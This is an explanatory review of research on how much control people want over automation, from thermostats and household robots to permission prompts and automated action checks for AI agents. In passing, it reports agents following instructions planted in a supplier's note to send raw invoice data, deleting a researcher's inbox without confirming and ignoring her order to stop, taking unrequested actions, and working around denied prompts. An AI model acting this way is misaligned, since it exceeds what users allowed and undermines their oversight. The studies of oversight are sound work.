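Residents also couldn't tell how the device interpreted what they did. A man working at home noticed that his house had warmed to about 80°F (27°C). The sensor hadn't detected him, so the thermostat had switched to its empty-house setting. He turned that feature off but didn't trust the change, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours. A week later, the air conditioning ran all day while he was out. He regretted turning the feature off, but left it off because he expected it to fail again.

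Others adapted their own behaviour to the software. After a week of playing with the dial, one man found that the schedule was "all over the map", so he erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Months later he deleted some temporary settings, and the thermostat stopped learning. He never found out why, and thought it was probably his fault.

Yang and Newman name nine participants who said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough and eight who said the learning worked badly. Many of the satisfied participants had regular routines or kept to steady temperatures. A schedule learned from last week is useful only if this week is similar. These participants' satisfaction doesn't show that they could have directed the thermostat if their lives had changed, as the man with the visiting daughter discovered.

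Giving people more control over heating may not increase energy use much, although the risk of waste is one reason to limit that control. *Genie* (2016), a study of office buildings, compared ordinary wall thermostats with a software version that gave office workers more information about the system's state and more control over it. The workers were more comfortable with the software, and the effect on energy use was minimal. The result might not apply to homes, partly because the workers weren't paying for the energy.

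### Several residents and one schedule

A household device usually has several users, who may want different things. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12. In ten of the families, the father had put the air conditioning in a child's bedroom on an automatic schedule.

One of these fathers, called Brandon in the paper, is an engineer who enjoys connecting devices. His daughter Emma doesn't fall asleep at the same time every night, so a fixed schedule didn't suit her. Her mother, Ashley, now has the job of starting the air conditioner's switch-off timer by hand once Emma is asleep, and she often forgets. The automation also lets Brandon check whether she has done it, and he messages her when he sees the next morning that the air conditioner is still running.

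Other families had similar problems with who could change what. Heather had to use her husband's phone to alter the air-conditioning schedule. In another home, the voice assistant understood eight-year-old Henry best and his mother worst, so she asked him to give commands for her. Tyler, a father, sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights by voice in the morning, and she thought the assistant was broken. These homes were highly automated and people could control the automation, but one person in each home had most of that control.

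Tyler wanted automation to prevent arguments about the temperature. "The best way is no communication," he said. "I just use smart devices." But a schedule only applies one person's preference until someone else learns how to change it, so the disagreement remains.

His whole family also lost control when the network failed. Tyler said people could still operate things by hand, but might forget they needed to after a long time with automation. Bainbridge's operators lost their skills in much the same way, though at home the result was usually only a dark or stuffy room.

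*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, argues that engineers should treat residents' overrides of a device as information about what has gone wrong, rather than as mistakes by the residents. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) A resident who turns the heating down may be too hot, but she may also be saving money, correcting the device's error about who is at home, or avoiding an argument with someone else in the room. The device records when she changed the setting but not why.

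Slow systems make this harder. A room may take an hour to warm up, so a resident can't easily tell whether the heating didn't register her request, misinterpreted it or is still warming the room. The review recommends that the system show her its current state, how it has interpreted the situation, what will happen, how long that will take and how she can correct it. This goes further than Shneiderman's rules by including the system's interpretation and its next step. But that much information is hard to fit on a thermostat, and Yang and Newman found that people wanted explanations mainly when something had gone wrong.

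Families can avoid some of these problems if they can choose how much to automate. *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) recommends letting families decide whether each action happens automatically, appears as a suggestion or waits for someone to start it. It also recommends that designers let people stop or undo an action immediately. If a child can't bear a sudden bright light, a parent should be able to turn it off at once without having to find the right app.

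### Four robots and six household jobs

A household robot could be more useful than a thermostat, but it could also do more damage. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people how much control they would want over one. The participants were recruited at an American university and were aged 18 to 34; 18 of them were women. They watched a 90-second video of a real robot and read descriptions of four ways of running it. For each way, they answered six questions about their sense of agency on a scale from 1 to 5.

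The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the answers. Leaving out an adjustment for people who said they trusted outsiders, it is:

predicted rating = 3.37 − 0.87A − 2.00T + 0.98AT

A is 1 if the robot acts by itself and 0 if a person steers it. T is 1 if a third party programs or steers the robot, and 0 if the user does. The manufacturer of a fully autonomous robot counts as a third party.

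| Robot | A | T | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations, then works by itself | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| It works by itself, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it by remote control | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

The robot's autonomy lowered people's ratings of their sense of agency by nearly a point when no third party was involved, but made almost no difference when one was. Yang and colleagues conclude that an autonomous robot can preserve much of its user's sense of agency, provided that the user programs it.

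That may be right, but the descriptions differed in other ways. The robot that learned from demonstrations came with a controller, so a dissatisfied user could take over. The fully autonomous robot was described with no mention of a controller, and as one that might start jobs nobody had asked for. People may have preferred the trainable robot because they could correct it midway or because it wouldn't surprise them, rather than because they had taught it.

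Participants also ranked the four robots for different household jobs. The researchers described eight but dropped two that had confused people.

The two robots that worked by themselves were the most popular for watering plants and fetching the mail while the user was away. People saw little risk in these jobs and didn't want to be very involved. More than a third still raised worries about trust or security, such as a stranger seeing their packages and address.

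Participants disagreed more about feeding the dog and playing board games with a sick mother. They most often ranked the robot they steered themselves first, but differed on the second choice. Some wanted a human operator if they couldn't do it themselves, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter. Roughly 20% mentioned distrusting outside operators, and all of them preferred the robot they had trained.

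Most people wanted to steer the robot themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, and the fully autonomous robot was the least popular option. These tasks aren't especially complicated, which supports the researchers' view that risk affects how much control people want more than complexity does.

People who want control over a risky job wouldn't necessarily do it better. Steering a robot arm through a kitchen from the office is probably difficult, and some participants doubted that they could do it well. None of them tried it, since the survey used only descriptions. A parent who had tried it and dropped things might rank the robots differently.

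### An assistant that does the task and one that guides

With office software, researchers can watch people use the automation they say they want. For *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) built two AI assistants and tested them with 20 people in Google Sheets and Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. About half of the participants often used spreadsheets, and none had used Figma.

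The automatic assistant tried to carry out a whole request by itself. The guided assistant gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the buttons to press, and offered to do the simple or repetitive steps. Before it did a step, the user could check and edit the details it had taken from the request. Each participant used both assistants for tasks such as charting sales of the five best-selling products or designing a login page.

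With guidance, 18 of the 20 people felt more in control when using the spreadsheet, and 16 did when using the design program. They also got much more done.

| Result | Automatic assistant | Guided assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet: average share of steps completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Spreadsheet: average accuracy | 12% | 82% |
| Spreadsheet: people who finished completely | 0 | 11 |
| Design: average share of steps completed | 20% | 55% |
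| Design: average accuracy | 5% | 40% |
| Design: people who finished completely | 0 | 6 |
| Trial-and-error attempts, both programs | 192 | 89 |

The automatic assistant's failures explain much of this. When a user asked it to colour the quantities above 40 in a column, it might colour the entire sheet. About three-quarters of the trial-and-error attempts with it involved undoing its mistakes, and six people gave up on it. One participant said she felt helpless because it did everything at once and she couldn't see what had gone wrong.

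Khurana and colleagues wanted the automatic assistant to fail sometimes, as real products did. But it tended to fail when a request combined several jobs, and they had deliberately designed the test tasks to have several steps. It also ran on an older AI model than the guided assistant and searched for information differently. The experiment therefore compares an unreliable automatic assistant with a more useful guided one, and can't show how much of the difference in felt control came from the guidance itself. AI assistants have improved greatly since then. If the automatic one had succeeded, people might have felt more in control of it, as Wen and colleagues' students did when a computer quietly helped them steer a dot.

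The experiment also doesn't show how much extra time guidance takes, because the paper reports no completion times. Twelve participants thought the guided assistant saved them time, while some thought the same of the automatic one. Some participants found the guided assistant's instructions too detailed for things they already knew how to do, and five struggled to follow the suggested steps.

Six of the 20 participants preferred the automatic assistant. Most of these were men who worked in computer science and were comfortable fixing its output. One said he didn't care how to make shapes in Figma and just wanted to get the work done. A participant over 55 also preferred it, because they had little patience for experimenting.

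Sixteen participants also said that guidance helped them learn the steps, and about half used what they had learned in a later task. Eleven felt dependent on the automatic assistant and doubted that they could do a similar job alone. That dependence may not matter to someone who makes one chart a year, but it should matter a good deal to an accountant who has to notice when the assistant has coloured the wrong cells.

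The need for guidance changes as people learn. In a follow-up study, ten people used Photoshop with instructions that skipped any step they had already completed. All four experienced users liked this, and the novices liked being able to go back to a step. A researcher secretly chose which instructions to show, so the test is better evidence of what people want than of whether software can provide it.

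### Chores and things worth doing

The man who didn't care about shapes in Figma wanted a finished page, but people who play the piano usually do it because they want to play. Shneiderman says of such activities that "the goal is in the doing". How much control a person wants over a task therefore depends partly on why they do it.

In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in the activities people would hand over to a robot. They used a survey in which 1,949 people each rated, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted a robot to do 50 of about 2,000 tasks. The researchers grouped the tasks into activities and compared the ratings with two American government surveys, one of how people spend their time and one of how they feel during different activities.

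The time an activity took did not predict whether people wanted a robot to do it, although the researchers had expected it to. People most wanted robots to do activities that made them less happy or caused them more pain. Cleaning jobs such as mopping floors and scrubbing bathrooms ranked near the top. Women's wish to automate was linked more to stress, and men's to unhappiness.

The result about time depends partly on the researchers' decision to average over the whole population, including people who never did the activity. Golf takes players about three hours a day, but only 0.02 hours on this measure. An activity that takes a few people a long time would therefore count as quick. The surveys also covered different people, so they show that demand for robots is higher for unpopular activities, but not that individuals want to automate the activities they personally dislike.

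Even so, the finding fits well with the survey about household robots. People seem happiest to be uninvolved when a task is unpleasant and a mistake would do little harm, as with mopping a floor. Sorting medicine is dull too, but a mistake could be dangerous, so someone might gladly hand over the work and still want to check the result.

People also differ in what they consider a chore. Brandon enjoyed setting up his one-button controls for its own sake, while Ashley regarded this as his hobby and thought the controls unnecessary in a small home. Samantha, another mother in Hong and colleagues' study, looked in on her children at bedtime and adjusted the air conditioning if they were wrapped tightly in their blankets. A sensor might take over the adjustment, but she might still want to look in on them.

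Parents also spent a lot of time reminding children to turn off lights. A motion sensor could save the same electricity, but the children wouldn't learn to avoid waste, which most of the parents considered a family virtue. Hong and colleagues suggest leaving some of these reminders to people. But Ashley found giving them exhausting, and another mother said it happened "all day, every day". Samantha's son Noah proposed a robot that would step in when someone needed to adjust the air conditioning. When she asked whether it would work better than her reminders, he said yes, "because it is not a person".

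## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can be hard to keep track of, because it may read dozens of files, run programs and send messages while its user does something else. Many agents therefore stop before certain actions and show a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny the action. In principle, this gives the user a veto over every step that matters, but she may have to consider a hundred prompts a day. Two experiments published in August 2026 suggest that how well people review these prompts depends heavily on the circumstances.

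### Five ways to stop a wrong email

An accountant asks an agent to check her suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to the company's auditor. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. A few steps later, it asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

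The accountant could try to prevent this in at least five ways:

- She could approve each action. But the prompt shows a permitted tool, the right recipient and an ordinary file name, so she would probably allow it.
- She could approve a plan before the agent starts. The plan would have looked fine too, because the agent departed from it only after reading the note.
- She could write standing rules, which allow, forbid or require a prompt for a whole type of action. A rule that allowed emails to the auditor would let the file through, and a rule against all emails would also stop the totals.
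- She could leave routine checks to a second AI model, which lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. This works only if the second model takes into account both her original instruction and where the file came from.
- She could interrupt the agent, provided that she was watching when it copied the rows.

She can combine these, and her choice largely determines which of the five user roles she has. The roles range from an operator, who invokes or approves every action, to an observer, who can only read a log and stop everything.

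Commercial products don't always give users much choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products tended either to interrupt people with many prompts or to let an AI model review actions in a way users could hardly see or influence. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted users about every action that its permission settings covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a web browser, they couldn't set permissions for the browser.

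### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve each action unless they chose another setting. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team subscribers, and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells the product and tells customers that they will get more done with fewer interruptions.

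Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual actions out of habit.

To test this, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

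The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only 6 that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, and 110 would still have gotten through.

Testers also got worse as prompts accumulated, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance stayed the same. Operators in quiet control rooms lose attention in a similar way, although these testers were busy rather than bored.

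The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. The automated check's score alone doesn't show how useful the check is, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Its usefulness also depends on how many harmless commands it blocks, which Anthropic doesn't report for this experiment.

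Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

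Automated review takes decisions away from users, but by these figures they were making them badly. Users can still add rules about what the check must never allow, and Claude Code goes back to asking them for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. However, they lose the chance to notice dangerous actions that the check lets through, such as the 116 it missed in the experiment.

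Although Anthropic reported a detection rate of only 13.6%, it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice may be sound, because someone who spends ten minutes examining one important change is in a better position than someone dismissing their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

In the other August experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some evening planning. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages.

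Each person used one of three permission designs.

| Design | Who decided | Average number of prompts | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The participant | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | An AI model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 excess ones | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | The participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four types of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

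The four types were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer excess actions than requiring approval of every action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

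The rules did little to protect people because most of them postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask, 16 forbade the action and 10 allowed it. The excess actions went ahead 148 times in this group. Participants had approved a prompt in 133 of those cases, and the other 15 ran automatically.

An "ask" rule produces the same prompt that the first group saw, yet people with rules approved 66.8% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Selection explains some of that gap, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But the 39.6% in the table already includes everything that "never" blocked, and it is still the lowest figure. The smaller number of prompts doesn't explain the gap either, since people with automated review saw about as many and approved 46.1% of the excess actions. Perhaps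 writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't confirm or rule this out.

The groups were also small, with only 35 people writing rules, and Yan assigned the last recruits to that group without randomising. The pattern was much the same among the 94 people who were randomly assigned.

Choosing "never" would sometimes have had no downside. The assistant didn't need private information for any of the day's tasks, so forbidding access to it would have blocked two excess actions and no useful ones. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for it. They didn't know in advance what the tasks would be, so keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent.

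Participants rated their control highly in all three designs, and the ratings did not differ reliably between people with rules and either of the other groups. Yan concludes that feeling in control didn't mean having stronger protection. The feeling was not necessarily an illusion, because Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned task didn't require it, even if the participant wanted it, as someone who approved a $25 airport lounge pass may have.

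Before the simulated day, participants had said which kinds of action an assistant should take automatically, ask about or never take. The outcomes matched those answers about 75% of the time when every action needed approval and 74% with automated review, and the rules did not do reliably worse than automated review. By this measure, the rules look much less harmful. More worryingly, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for excess actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

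Programmers seem to make the opposite choice when they write rules. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing it to run some commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Many allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive as allowing everything, because such a program can delete files or send data. Much of the difference is probably because Yan's participants wrote their rules before they had seen any prompts, while programmers can write one whenever the prompts become annoying.

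### Why people caught more in one experiment

People rejected 13.6% of the bad actions in the experiment with the testers' commands, which were clearly dangerous, but 59.6% in the experiment with the simulated day, where some of the excess actions were hardly objectionable. For example, most people allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight. The experiments also differed in nearly every other respect.

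| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved every action |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Bad actions | One in a session | 7 of 18 |
| Prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Wording | Computer commands | Plain descriptions, such as "Read your recent bank transactions" |
| Main task | Coding | Deciding what to allow |

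The number of prompts can explain only part of the gap. Even early in a session, the testers rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

The rarity of bad actions probably matters more. A tester who has approved thirty harmless commands has good reason to expect the next to be harmless, whereas Yan's participants met something questionable every two or three prompts. But making bad actions a larger share of the prompts doesn't always help. On the simulated day, automated review removed most of the harmless prompts, leaving ten, of which seven concerned excess actions. People still blocked slightly fewer excess actions than when they saw all 18 prompts. This result doesn't show what would happen if bad actions went from one in a hundred prompts to one in ten.

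The clearest evidence on wording comes from Hossain and colleagues, who asked 80 volunteers to review 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones. They approved 43.3% when the prompt also gave the exact details, such as the file and recipient, and 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. They approved 24.2% when the prompt contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in a sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

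Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the log and the stated consequence was 7.9 points after adjustment, but the true difference could plausibly be zero (95% credible interval −3.8 to 19.7). People took 33 seconds per decision when the prompt stated the consequence, compared with 16 seconds for the ordinary prompt, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate actions (85.8% compared with 91.7%). A programmer with a hundred prompts a day would need nearly an hour to review them at 33 seconds each.

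Unclear wording also causes trouble outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but the script could contain anything. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. These numbers don't show which is riskier, because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong.

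The testers may have had more technical skill than Yan's participants, but they also had other work to do, while Yan's participants only had to answer prompts. A prompt interrupts a programmer who is trying to finish a piece of code, and clicking "allow" is the quickest way back to it. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Most users of agents are probably closer to the testers, since they delegate a task in order to do something else.

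### Approving a plan

The same users rejected 39% of plans, so they can be quite demanding. A plan usually arrives before the agent has changed anything, so sending it back wastes little work. Plans also deal with matters people have opinions on. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. These percentages are approximate because an AI model attributed the decisions from transcripts. Still, a user who is asked to approve a single command has to judge something she had mostly left to the agent.

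The rejections are a poor measure of safety. A user may reject a plan because it is dangerous, but presumably she more often rejects it because she wanted something else or has thought of a better way. A sensible plan also doesn't guarantee sensible actions, as in the case of the accountant's invoices.

People can also approve the work in stages. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to repeat 25 steps. But checking every step can take as much effort as doing the job herself. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that places the checks to minimize the expected total time, including the time people spend finding a mistake, correcting it and having the agent redo the work.

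In one experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Intermediate checks reduced the time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred them. Agents are much more reliable now than they were in 2025, so the best schedule today would have fewer checks. The experiment also covered only mistakes that people could find and repair. A check after step 10 can't undo sending the wrong file to an auditor at step 8, so irreversible actions need their own prompts whatever the schedule.

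### Letting the agent run and stepping in

As people get used to an agent, they approve less and interrupt more. This is the main finding on supervision in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, when manual approval was still Claude Code's default. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which people interrupted rose from 5% among new users to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

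Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. The data fit that interpretation, but they also fit less favorable ones. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by clicking "deny", which doesn't count as an interruption. Once they turn the prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting, so the interruption rate would rise even if they paid no more attention than before. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start.

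People mostly gave the agent practical reasons for interrupting it, according to an AI model's classification. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These people were evidently following the work closely enough to help. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

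The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Most often, it stopped to have the user choose between approaches (35% of its stops). Users therefore do not have to watch constantly, but they depend on the agent to detect when it needs their input.

When an agent doesn't ask its user questions, it is hard for the user to know when to check its work. Six of the eight people in a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues said that being able to take over at any time left them unsure when to check. Supervising an agent is easier in programming than in most work, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Someone who has asked an agent for legal research may need to repeat much of it to find a mistake.

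An interruption also has to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, whereas a permission system outside the agent could have prevented the deletions.

An agent that stops promptly may still leave a task half done. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and pointed out that designers have to decide what happens to an action in progress. If someone interrupts an agent that has moved half her photographs to a new folder, it could stop at once, finish the move or put everything back. Each would be right in some circumstances, and she can't tell from a button marked "stop" which one to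 expect.

Denying a prompt can be just as ambiguous. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several of an agent's requests while fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and the programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, which is often useful, but a "deny" button doesn't let the user specify whether they mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

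### What people want to decide themselves

When surveyed, developers mostly say they want to approve AI's work before it takes effect. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI involved in their work. Three AI models sorted 1,535 answers into five levels of automation, and two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the sorting. In 74% of the answers, developers would let AI do no more than produce work that took effect only after approval. In another 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless a person vetoed it, and in 16% they would accept full automation. Most answers therefore put the limit between level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts only if a person approves, and level 6, where it acts unless a person objects in time.

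Long-standing users of Claude Code turn approval off in over 40% of their sessions. Many may see no conflict between this and wanting control, because they want to control what enters the product and care much less about how the agent produced it. They can let the agent run every command and still read the finished code before they accept it. But this leaves them exposed to commands that do harm before there is any finished code to read.

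How much developers were willing to delegate to AI depended on the work. They were most willing to hand over testing and security checks. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, they typically said AI could advise but not do the work. Developers were less willing to let AI make decisions about a task if they identified strongly with it, and more willing if they found it demanding. Those who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. These attitudes, together with experience and the type of work, explained only about 7% of the variation, while lasting differences between individuals explained considerably more. A single default setting is therefore unlikely to suit everyone on a team.

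Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions more directly, interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about prompts, 98.1% were more willing than usual to grant an agent read-only access, 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files, and 61.7% said they would never give it sensitive data. People may not enforce even the limits they consider firm. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant read their bank transactions when it offered to help with a budget.

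About half of the practitioners (47.7%) said they read prompts carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. The results from Anthropic's testers make it hard to believe that half of all users read carefully for long, though people may mean that they do so when something looks unusual. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

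Practitioners also use other kinds of control. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected the agent, 50.5% set limits in advance, and 40.2% sometimes let it run with little monitoring. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect only tiredness or a deadline.

Some actions bother people even when the agent performs them well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 mentioned the missing confirmation as a risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65, the highest of any task, and their trust averaged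 3.10, the lowest.

Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user is content with the result but wishes the agent had asked for approval before acting. One student noted having told the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have paused first. The student had not yet seen the email's exact words, so the request to send it did not amount to approving them.

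The students were much more relaxed when the agent checked which file to submit for a graded assignment, although a mistake there could have had worse consequences for them. On average, they rated their wish for it to ask first at only 2.40. They could look at the file themselves before submitting it, while the email had already reached someone else. The two tasks differed in other ways too, so the experiment can't show whether people object mainly to actions they can't undo or to those that other people see. Yan's participants showed a similar reluctance. When they decided on everything, the excess action they approved least often, out of seven, was a public post saying they were travelling.

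A preview of each outgoing message would have addressed the students' main complaint, and 15 of the 20 asked for better previews. It would also have avoided most of the burden of approving every action, because the agent had only one email to send. People may not need an approval prompt for smaller surprises. Eight students were surprised when the agent saved a schedule in their folder without mentioning it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest a running log of the files an agent touches, so that users can see such changes without approving each one.
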